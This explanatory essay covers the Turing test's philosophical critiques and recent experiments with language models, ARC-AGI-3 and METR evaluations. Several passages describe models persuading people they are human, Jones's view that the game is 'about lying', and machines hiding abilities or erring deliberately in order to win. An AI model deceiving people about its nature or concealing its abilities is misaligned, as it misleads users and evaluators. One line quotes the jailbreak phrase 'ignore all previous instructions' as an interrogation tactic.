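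The model therefore can't be a table of all sensible conversations. If it replies sensibly across a wide range of conversations that nobody has had before, it must calculate its replies from something far more compact. It could still have memorised a lot, since 6.5 × 10¹² bits can store a large library. Its answers to common questions may be close to recitation.

The comparison leaves open whether the model understands anything. It doesn't affect Searle's argument, because he let the people outside the room use any program they liked, including a compact one that generalises. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, takes his side. She writes that language models rely solely on statistical correlations, and that when they correct their mistakes they adjust to patterns without grasping what was wrong. She also notes that Searle's argument is about understanding,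 so good performance by a machine does not count against it. The two sides disagree about whether a machine that has extracted enough of the patterns in what people write thereby understands some of it.

Block thought a machine could do without a table of conversations and still not be intelligent. His example was a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He wrote that his table-lookup machine lacked a certain "richness" of information processing, and he wished he could say more about what that was. He later told Shieber that he had gone too far with a related claim about a robot that works out your replies from a description of your psychology.

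According to Shieber, critics of the test think of intelligence as like a cold, where someone can show all the symptoms without having the germ. Its defenders think of it as like fluency in Italian. If a man has talked to you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say that he is only pretending to be fluent. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and allows that some other argument might show that passing is not enough.

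### The seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flying, so they settle on a test. They watch a real seagull on one radar screen and a candidate machine on another, and they certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. Anything that passes certainly flies. But helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds would all fail, so the philosophers have invented a test for flying like a seagull. French thought the Turing test was likewise a test for thinking like a human.

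He supported this with what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on associations that people have picked up without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator measures volunteers' reaction times for many such pairs of words, then gives both players the same task during the test. The player whose times are closer to the volunteers' average is the human.

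If that seems unfair, the interrogator can ask for ratings, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, from 0 to 10. French thought the name was awful because it reminds us of "ugh", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" would be a poor name for a glamorous film star but a good one for a teddy bear, since it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". A computer can't look these words up, because they don't exist. The interrogator can also ask about ordinary words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who has played in a pile of them will understand the connection.

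The organisers cannot ban such questions either. French argued that every reasonable set of questions contains some, and he counted Turing's own question about a line in a sonnet among them. If your eyes were on your knees, you would have different associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors, and an interrogator could find this out without seeing you. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as we have.

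### Can a machine learn this from text?

French thought it virtually impossible for a machine to acquire all our associations except by living as we do. He considered it hopeless to program them in one at a time, because people could invent practically unlimited new words. This is Block's size problem again, and it has the same solution. A machine can work out a rating for "Flugly" from what it has learned about other words, without having stored one. People who have lived human lives have written a great deal about teddy bears and film stars, and their writing contains much of what they associate with them.

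Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried this with a search engine. His program estimated how closely two ideas are associated from how often the words for them appeared together in some 350 million web pages, and he reported that it gave appropriate answers to a sample of French's questions. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001), argued that the program failed even on simple questions because it ignored the context of the words in a question and how they were related. It added that even a better program would fail under a clever interrogator's questioning.

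The first of these objections is much weaker against language models. They learn to continue whole passages, which requires using context and the relations between words, not just counting which words occur together. Training on human text therefore weakens French's argument considerably, since living a human life is no longer the only plausible source of human associations. But it doesn't refute the argument, because people may share associations that they hardly ever write down, and a machine would also have to reproduce human reaction times.

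French's scoring also has a problem. It identifies the human as the player whose ratings are closer to the volunteers' average, but individual people differ from the average. Somebody who once had a bad experience with a teddy bear, for example, will give some odd ratings. A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people could easily be closer to the average than the person in the other room, and the interrogator would then pick the wrong player. She could look instead for the player whose ratings are suspiciously typical, but she would then be using a different test from French's.

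French's main point, that a seagull test can reject things that fly, does not depend on any of this. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) give a simple proof of something similar in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. In their version, one AI system imitates another, and a copy of the second system acts as interrogator. Suppose every copy of the second system knows a password and asks for it. An imitator that has never interacted with the system fails at once, however capable it is, but only because it lacks the password. If it can talk to a copy beforehand, it can ask for the password and then imitate the system perfectly. Most language models have in effect already interacted with their target, humans, because they learned from human writing.

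A machine may also fail because it isn't trying. Block mentions an intelligent machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest.

### Definition and evidence

A definition of thinking has to be right about imaginary cases as well as actual ones. Block's machine would pass the Turing test, so if you agree that it doesn't think, it refutes the claim that thinking is the same thing as passing the test. Any thinking machine that would fail the test also refutes that claim.

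The second claim is that passing is evidence of thinking, and the third is that failing is evidence against it. French's islanders are right to say that failing their test proves nothing, but if passing makes it more likely that a machine thinks, then failing must make it at least slightly less likely. The two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10 thinking machines would pass a hard test and only 1 in 1,000 unthinking ones would. If you first gave a machine a 50% chance of thinking, a pass would raise that to 99%, while a failure would lower it only to about 47%.

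An easy test is much less informative. If interrogators make small talk and ELIZA's tricks work on them, many unthinking machines will pass too, and a pass might barely raise your estimate that the machine thinks from 50%. So it matters a lot how long the conversation is and how unexpected the questions are. Searle could accept this arithmetic and still not be persuaded, because if a machine has only its program to make it understand, he puts its chance of understanding at zero before the test begins, and no score can raise it.

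## Have language models passed the Turing test?

Several language models, prompted to adopt a persona, have passed a short version of the Turing test in which ordinary people had five or fifteen minutes to question them. An older model almost always failed a stricter version with no time limit. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different models, prompts and interrogators, and because people disagree about what score counts as passing.

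### The San Diego experiments

The best-known tests are by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego. They first reported GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in March 2025, in the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), came out in May 2026 and added an experiment with longer games.

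For the five-minute games, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and, separately, 158 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator chatted with the person and the machine side by side on a split screen, then said which was human, how confident they were and why. The software delayed the machine's messages so that its speed would not give it away. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

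In the persona prompt, Jones and Bergen told a model to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. In the plain prompt, they told it that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts also included recent news and details that the human players would know, such as how much the study paid. Jones and Bergen included the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as a check, since interrogators who could not spot it were probably guessing.

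They analysed 1,023 five-minute games. For the longer experiment, 205 people on Prolific played 396 fifteen-minute games, which nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. The table gives the machines' win rates, with the number of games in brackets.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
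| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% (150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% | 56% (151) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% | 17% (95) |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% | – |

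The counts give rough 95% confidence intervals if the games are independent. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's interval runs from about 67% to 78% and LLaMa's from about 50% to 62%. GPT-5's runs from about 51% to 67%, so its lead over the human players is much less certain than GPT-4.5's. Jones and Bergen call GPT-5's lead marginally significant.

They take the longer games to show that the first result did not depend on time pressure. That seems broadly right, but LLaMa's results in the longer games should be compared with its five-minute games on Prolific, where it won 65%. Both LLaMa and ELIZA did about ten points worse with the longer limit. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are what you would expect if more time helps the interrogator.

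### Thirty per cent or fifty?

To fulfil Turing's forecast, a machine has to fool at least 30% of interrogators in five-minute games, and some people have treated this as the pass mark. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, and 33% of the judges thought that the chatbot Eugene Goostman was human. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. The chatbot had convinced 29% at a contest two years earlier.

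In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues object that the organisers mistook a prediction for a scoring rule. They also suggest that the judges made allowances for Goostman's poor conversation because it posed as a foreign child. Jones and Bergen's results give another reason to distrust the 30% mark. ELIZA, a program from 1966, came within three points of it among their Prolific interrogators, so reaching it shows little about a machine.

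Turing's criterion compared the machine with a man imitating a woman, so Temtsin and colleagues ran that game too. Of their 37 interrogators, 16 (43%) correctly picked out the man, which is not significantly different from guessing. They concluded that 50%, or parity, is a reasonable substitute for running this game.

Whether GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt passed depends on the mark chosen. Its 36% win rate is above the 30% mark but well below parity. Even whether it cleared 30% is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from about 28% to 43%, and the model won only 28% of its games among the undergraduates.

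Parity is 50% only when the interrogator has to choose between a person and a machine. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one hidden player and says whether it is human. People sometimes mistake real humans for machines, so parity in this test means being judged human as often as real humans are. When Jones and Bergen ran such a test in 2024, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to be human 67% of the time. *Who are you?* describes a much larger two-party game, in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players talking to a bot identified it 60% of the time, so the bots fooled them 40% of the time. That rate is high enough to meet Turing's forecast but doesn't show parity.

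The test for parity is also easier to pass with fewer games. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, and a small sample can rarely rule out 50%. LLaMa with the persona prompt passed among the undergraduates with a win rate of 45%. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won only 42% of its games on Prolific, which was not significantly below 50% either. Jones and Bergen don't claim that the plain prompt was enough, because both models clearly failed with it among the undergraduates.

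GPT-4.5's 73% needs no such allowance, since it was significantly *above* 50% in both groups. But it is an odd result for a test of whether people can tell two things apart. Someone who reversed each interrogator's verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The interrogators were evidently noticing some difference between the model and the people, and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen admit that in one sense this could count as failing, but reply that if two real people competed, one of them might also seem human more often than the other.

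### What did the interrogators ask?

Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, usually by asking about the other player's day or job. In half of the games, interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the player was human. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind when he wrote about arithmetic and chess.

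Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (such as "ignore all previous instructions"). Few tried either. It is unclear whether the strange messages helped, since the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway. But the result is what you would expect from Shieber's argument about prepared answers.

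Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model can easily imitate such writing. This counts against French's view that a machine must have lived a human life to pass, though hardly anyone seems to have asked the subcognitive questions he proposed.

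When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some could only say that one player felt right. One of the more accurate reasons for calling a player human was that the player didn't know something. Similar reasoning occasionally helped ELIZA, which some interrogators chose because they thought no AI would be so sarcastic or rude. Its wins were therefore not all due to people seeing intelligence in it.

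In practice, the test is considerably easier than the oral examination Turing imagined, because four exchanges of small talk would not reveal much about a machine or a human stranger.

### Why did GPT-4-Turbo fail?

Temtsin and colleagues, whose paper appeared two months before Jones and Bergen's preprint, wanted to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They brought students and others from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand into a laboratory, and excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing did not want experts. Each interrogator had two laptops, one for each hidden player, and practised with a dummy chatbot until they were comfortable. The interrogators had no time limit. Once they had decided, they labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN" with sticky notes.

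Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as a machine. Its win rate of about 3% was far lower than ELIZA's in San Diego.

Temtsin and colleagues blame the five-minute limit for the better results that other researchers had reported. Their own games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of their 74 games, including those between a man and a woman, ended within five. But the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen's later experiment is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, since GPT-5 and LLaMa both won more than half of their fifteen-minute games. An interrogator who can continue for forty minutes still has an advantage over one who must stop at fifteen. This could explain some of the difference, but hardly a fall from 59% to 3%.

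The interrogators may have mattered more. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 20 percentage points less often against San Diego undergraduates than against Prolific participants. The undergraduates could ask each other about campus slang and places to have lunch, and they asked more logic and maths questions. Temtsin's players also came from one university, were carefully briefed, and had an experimenter waiting outside. They probably took the game more seriously than people doing paid tasks at home. Even so, GPT-4.5 won 69% of its games against the San Diego undergraduates.

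The remaining differences, the model and the prompt, probably explain most of the disagreement. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model than GPT-4.5, and Temtsin and colleagues chose it over GPT-4 partly because it was cheaper. They told it to be a student at Canterbury, to write "in formal language" in up to two sentences, to chat casually, and to make frequent grammatical errors. A student who wrote this way would seem odd in a chat. Jones and Bergen had tested five prompts and seven language models beforehand and kept the combinations that fooled people best.

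Both approaches are legitimate, but they answer different questions. A test of whether any language model can pass should use the best prompts available. Temtsin and colleagues showed that one model with one prompt failed badly, and they acknowledged that rapid progress would make regular retesting necessary. But they went too far in their conclusion, where they declined to guess how long it would be before a machine had "any chance" of passing. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to run their procedure, with no time limit and well-briefed interrogators, on a current model with a prompt like Jones and Bergen's.

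### A test in Finnish

A test in Finland came fairly close to this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to fail because models learn from much less Finnish text than English, and spoken Finnish is very different from formal written Finnish. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had found it hard to imitate majority Finns.

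Thirty-six people finished the experiment in May 2026, each acting as interrogator in one game and as the hidden human in another. After each question, the interrogator saw the answers from the human and ChatGPT 5.2 together and recorded a verdict before asking the next one. At the end, 17 interrogators (47%) were right, 16 (44%) were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed under the rule Segersven and Henttonen had preregistered.

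This is weaker evidence of parity than it looks because there were so few interrogators. Segersven and Henttonen subtracted the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones, which gave a score of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval was roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, interrogators who reached a verdict would be right about two times in three. The study does show that Finnish interrogators identified the model far less reliably than Temtsin's interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo.

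A longer game does not necessarily give the interrogator more evidence. The Finnish games had no time limit either and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the interrogators asked only about five questions each. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, or about eleven from each side.

Segersven and Henttonen also told the model the length of the human's answer and instructed it to write one about as long. This stopped interrogators from identifying the model by answer length, which is weak evidence of its grasp of Finnish life. But it also removed a clue that interrogators might have used in an ordinary chat, and Segersven and Henttonen say they don't know how much this helped the model.

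The most common mistake concerned colloquial Finnish. Sixteen interrogators cited it as a reason for a verdict, 23 times in all, and always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one game the interrogator asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. The human advised investing in Bitcoin on turning 18. The model's answer was blander, but it left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form, so the interrogator took it for the human's.

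In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders tend to get the local way of speaking slightly wrong. The Finnish interrogators sensibly judged by language too, but this no longer worked.

Some other clues still help people identify a machine. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In San Diego, questions about human experience had been nearly useless. The climbers may have done better because they knew the experience of climbing in detail, whereas nearly anyone can write plausibly about something as common as the wind.

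### Did the persona prompt do the work?

The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. A natural objection is that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test, since they worked out what kind of person an interrogator would find believable and the model only followed their instructions.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. They add that somebody could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, which would not change what we should conclude. This is a convincing answer to the question of whether the system passed, and Turing himself was willing to allow tricks.

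Unlike Block's table, the persona prompt doesn't supply replies to most questions an interrogator might ask, so the model has to work out what a shy teenager would say about topics the prompt doesn't mention.

But the choice of character can make the game easier. People expect short, vague answers from an introverted young person who isn't taking the game seriously, just as they expected mistakes from a Ukrainian boy of 13. Temtsin and colleagues noticed that a similar persona, which Jones and Bergen had used in 2024, resembled Goostman. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone cannot win a three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is up against. The Finnish results make this less persuasive. If interrogators treat slang as proof of humanity, a model that uses slang will beat a person who writes properly, whatever else either of them says.

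Researchers could measure the effect by giving the human players the same instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If they did, the model's 73% win rate would fall towards 50%, which would show that its extra wins were due to the character.

Another worry is that the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human. The plain prompt told them they were in a Turing test and what the goal was, but they still did badly. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

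The Finnish test suggests that this has changed, at least for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona. They described their experiment to it, asked it to suggest a prompt, and used the result, adding only the instruction about length. The model described a Finn between 18 and 35, chatting casually, who forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and writes like someone used to typing quickly on a phone, with warnings against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. So it could identify fairly well what gives a language model away. It may have learned some of this from reports of earlier Turing tests, but a person preparing for the game could read those too.

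### Humanlikeness and deception

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human and avoids their idea of a machine. They do not claim to have shown that GPT-4.5 thinks. In 1950 a machine that could discuss poetry would have seemed human because no machine could do it. Computers are now good at so many intellectual tasks that too much knowledge can count against a player. Whether humanlikeness is worth measuring in advanced AI is a separate question.

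If this is right, a score depends on the interrogators as well as the model, and some researchers have begun to change who does the judging. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) presents 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations for testing automated judges. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people and GPT-5 both acted as interrogators and judged the same kinds of answers. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups where everyone was both a player and a judge, and the models still sometimes passed for people.

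The test also measures skill at deception, since the model has to make someone believe something false. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. The experiments measured what the models could do when researchers told them to pretend, not how often they would deceive anyone without being told to. But a fraudster can write a persona prompt as easily as a psychologist can, so the score with the prompt is the relevant one for judging the risk of fraud.

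Neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often consistently predicted how well interrogators did. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, pay people extra for being right, or tell them after each round whether they had been. They think practice with feedback might help. It could make a large difference, because interrogators were wrong about GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than if they had guessed. They had noticed something that distinguished it from a person, and might only need to learn that it was a sign of the machine.

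## Does resembling a person measure the abilities that matter in advanced AI?

A high win rate in a Turing test shows that a machine can talk like a person. People with hopes or fears about advanced AI mostly care about other abilities, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, designing a drug or working for a week without supervision. A machine that does these things unusually well has to hide those abilities in a Turing test. Researchers have devised other tests that measure these abilities directly. Their scores don't settle whether any machine has human-level intelligence, partly because people disagree about what that means.

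### Beaks and feathers

Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that passing the test was a bad goal for AI research. Like French, they compared AI with flight. They likened disguising a capable computer as a human to "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". For centuries people tried to copy birds, which made sense while nobody knew what kept a bird in the air. The Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, stability and power-to-weight ratio as separate problems, which they solved using box kites and launch catapults. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, and nobody thinks aeronautics has failed because they can't land on a branch.

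They also asked who would want a machine that could pass for a person. Humans are already plentiful, and computers are useful largely because they differ from us. A dog would lose any imitation game, but dogs plainly have minds of some kind, and a machine with a dog's abilities would be worth building.

Hayes and Ford thought the game was a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when the interrogators fail to find a difference, which may only mean that they asked poor questions. The small talk in the San Diego games supports this objection. Hayes and Ford also complained that the game cannot measure partial success, but this objection has held up less well. They expected a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of his remarks to lose almost every time, so a machine would either pass or score close to zero. In San Diego, win rates ranged from 17% to 76%.

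Gonçalves's reading of the game as an illustration may clear Turing of these charges, but it doesn't help anyone who uses a win rate to measure AI today. Gonçalves also argues that we learned two things when machines passed. They generalise much better once they have enough data and computing power, and they can master language from patterns in how people use words, without hand-written rules. He asks who would have claimed, before this happened, that using language takes no intelligence, which is a good answer to anyone who finds the achievement trivial. But both discoveries came from training language models, and we would have made them even if nobody had run a Turing test.

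### Hiding an ability

Hayes and Ford wrote that a machine in the imitation game must "take care not to exhibit any inhuman talents". One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then went back and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges in the same competition mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

Turing's machine, which gets sums wrong on purpose, can win the imitation game no more often than a machine that talks equally well but can't add. It would win less often if it gave the right answers instantly. So once a machine is better than people at something, further improvement can't help it win and may make it lose more often. Knowing what a person would get wrong does help it win, but that is only one of many real abilities. Developers who trained a machine to win as often as possible would also be training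 it to hide its strengths, which would make its other abilities harder to measure.

### The Turing trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to imitating people because of what it could do to workers. He distinguishes automation, in which machines copy what people already do and can replace them, from augmentation, in which machines let people do new things and so make them more valuable. Workers who are replaced lose bargaining power and political influence, and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. He calls this a trap because they then have little power to change it. Brynjolfsson accepts that human-like AI could create enormous wealth, but he argues that engineers, businesses and governments have too much incentive to automate and too little to augment.

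He also thinks copying human work is not ambitious enough. If the legendary craftsman Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had leisure and all the clay pots they wanted, but their sick would still have been treated with incense and chanting. Most of the value economies have created since then came from goods and services that did not exist at the time.

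Gonçalves finds the distinction between automation and augmentation vague. You could say the nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented its operator, but this ignores the craftsmen who lost their livelihoods. He would rather blame an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation than Turing's 1950 thought experiment.

The knitting frame also shows that a machine can replace people without resembling them. Ordinary buyers couldn't tell its fabric from handmade. Abandoning the Turing test therefore wouldn't protect anyone from Brynjolfsson's trap, which depends on what machines can do and who owns them.

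### Unfamiliar games

Instead of testing whether machines resemble people, researchers can give them a benchmark, a standard set of difficult tasks, and count how many they complete. But a machine may have practised on similar tasks. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data, rather than intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and his ARC puzzles are meant to be unlike anything the system has seen.

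The current version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The human baseline is 100%. A machine doesn't have to pass for a person to do well, and playing better than people counts in its favour.

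Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very quickly. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both from the first months after the games appeared. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model keeps between moves.

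ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI had argued for these two features that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

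OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but it has a reasonable case. A person playing a game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning may underrate the model. But a comparison between companies needs the same conditions for everyone. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW made this mistake too. As with GPT-4.5's persona prompt, the higher number is the relevant one if you want to know what the model can do with good support.

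The lower score is still remarkable. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and ARC Prize reports that it described the games to itself as logical rules in its own shorthand. In a statement OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called its performance "a meaningful step change". But ARC Prize declined to call the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The games also have definite rules and goals, and doing well at them doesn't guarantee that Astra could run a laboratory.

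ARC-AGI-3 replaced a version on which scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate the best systems. With the Provider Adapter, scores on ARC-AGI-3 have reached the same point in about six months.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It first times skilled people on each task. It then gives the tasks to the agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. Because the horizon is measured in human time, an agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people an hour in five minutes.

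The curve has roughly the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply the chance falls. If h is one hour and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. An employer who needs an 80% success rate could therefore trust this agent only with tasks of up to 15 minutes, a quarter of its time horizon.

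METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but the agent can do them in any way, so inhuman talents are an advantage. A time horizon is also better evidence than a game score of whether an agent can keep a piece of work going. But the result depends on which tasks METR chooses, and those tasks need clear instructions and a definite way of scoring success, which much human work lacks. And when an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the tested range, so METR can say little more than that the time horizon is longer than its tests can measure.

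### Machines that imitate machines

Mitropolsky and colleagues propose a generalised Turing test that keeps the imitation but uses no humans. The judge is a copy of the system being imitated, and it is equally likely to meet the imitator or another copy of itself. If A is imitating B, A counts as indistinguishable from B when B correctly identifies which of the two it has met with a probability of at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance that the experimenter chooses. The definition comes from cryptography, where a code is good if nobody can tell its output from random noise much better than by guessing.

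The experiment consisted of 2,160 games between nine language models from late April 2026. The table shows how often three of the strongest models gave the right verdict. When a judge was paired with its own model, the right verdict was "same".

| Judge | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 3.1 Pro | Against Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | 36 of 38 | 39 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
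| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

GPT-5.4 imitated Claude Opus impressively. Claude Opus recognised its own copies almost every time, but it also took GPT-5.4 for a copy of itself in all 40 games. The top row, where GPT-5.4 is the judge, is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 rejected Claude Opus in 39 of 40 games, but it also rejected most of its own copies. If it meets the two equally often, it is right about 58% of the time, so Claude Opus passes with ε set at 0.1. An imitator can therefore pass because the judge is bad at recognising its own copies, which is much like the problem Hayes and Ford warned about with human judges.

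Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore also gave each model a score that averages how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. Gemini came first with 0.77, followed by Claude Opus with 0.75 and GPT-5.4 with 0.73. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, came last with 0.45. This ranking is close to those on the usual leaderboards, which suggests that imitation can track ability when the judges are capable and ask hard questions.

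Style still mattered a lot for some pairs. Claude Opus normally caught Qwen3 32B, one of the weakest models, in 24 of 25 games. When the experimenters told it to ignore style and identity and test what the other player could do, it caught Qwen in only 7 of 25. When they also told it to ask difficult questions, it caught Qwen in 15. Claude Opus had evidently been relying on how Qwen wrote, even though the two models differ greatly in ability.

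This test could remain useful after human interrogators no longer are, because its judges improve along with the players. But a system that imitates a weaker one must still hide any abilities the weaker one lacks. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that their scores measure general intelligence.

### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Individual people have it although none knows everything, and we recognise it from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines the same way.

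Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any humans reach it. They conclude that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived.

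Chen and colleagues' argument depends on Turing's idea of judging a mind by what it does, not on win rates alone. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out that Turing had a precise idea of a universal *computing* machine, but that it is not clear he would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Turing's 1950 paper contains the word "intelligence" only once outside its title. Chen and colleagues can claim Turing's support for judging by behaviour, but hardly for any particular account of general intelligence.

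Part of the dispute is about definitions. Chen and colleagues agree that current language models do not form their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but speaking only when asked. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly requires forming and pursuing new goals in new situations. Both sides accept the same description of the machines, so no experiment could decide between them. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition shifts. Chen and colleagues measure general intelligence against what humans can do, but when critics suggest that it requires controlling a body, Chen and colleagues reject that requirement as biased towards humans.

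*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Brynjolfsson avoids the phrase "human-level" for a similar reason, since there is no single scale with humans at the top. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any of us, and chimpanzees beat us at some tests of short-term memory. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if you treat a mental capacity as all or nothing, one kind of task at which people succeed and a model fails seems to prove that the model lacks the capacity entirely. It is more useful to ask which abilities a system has and how reliably it shows them.

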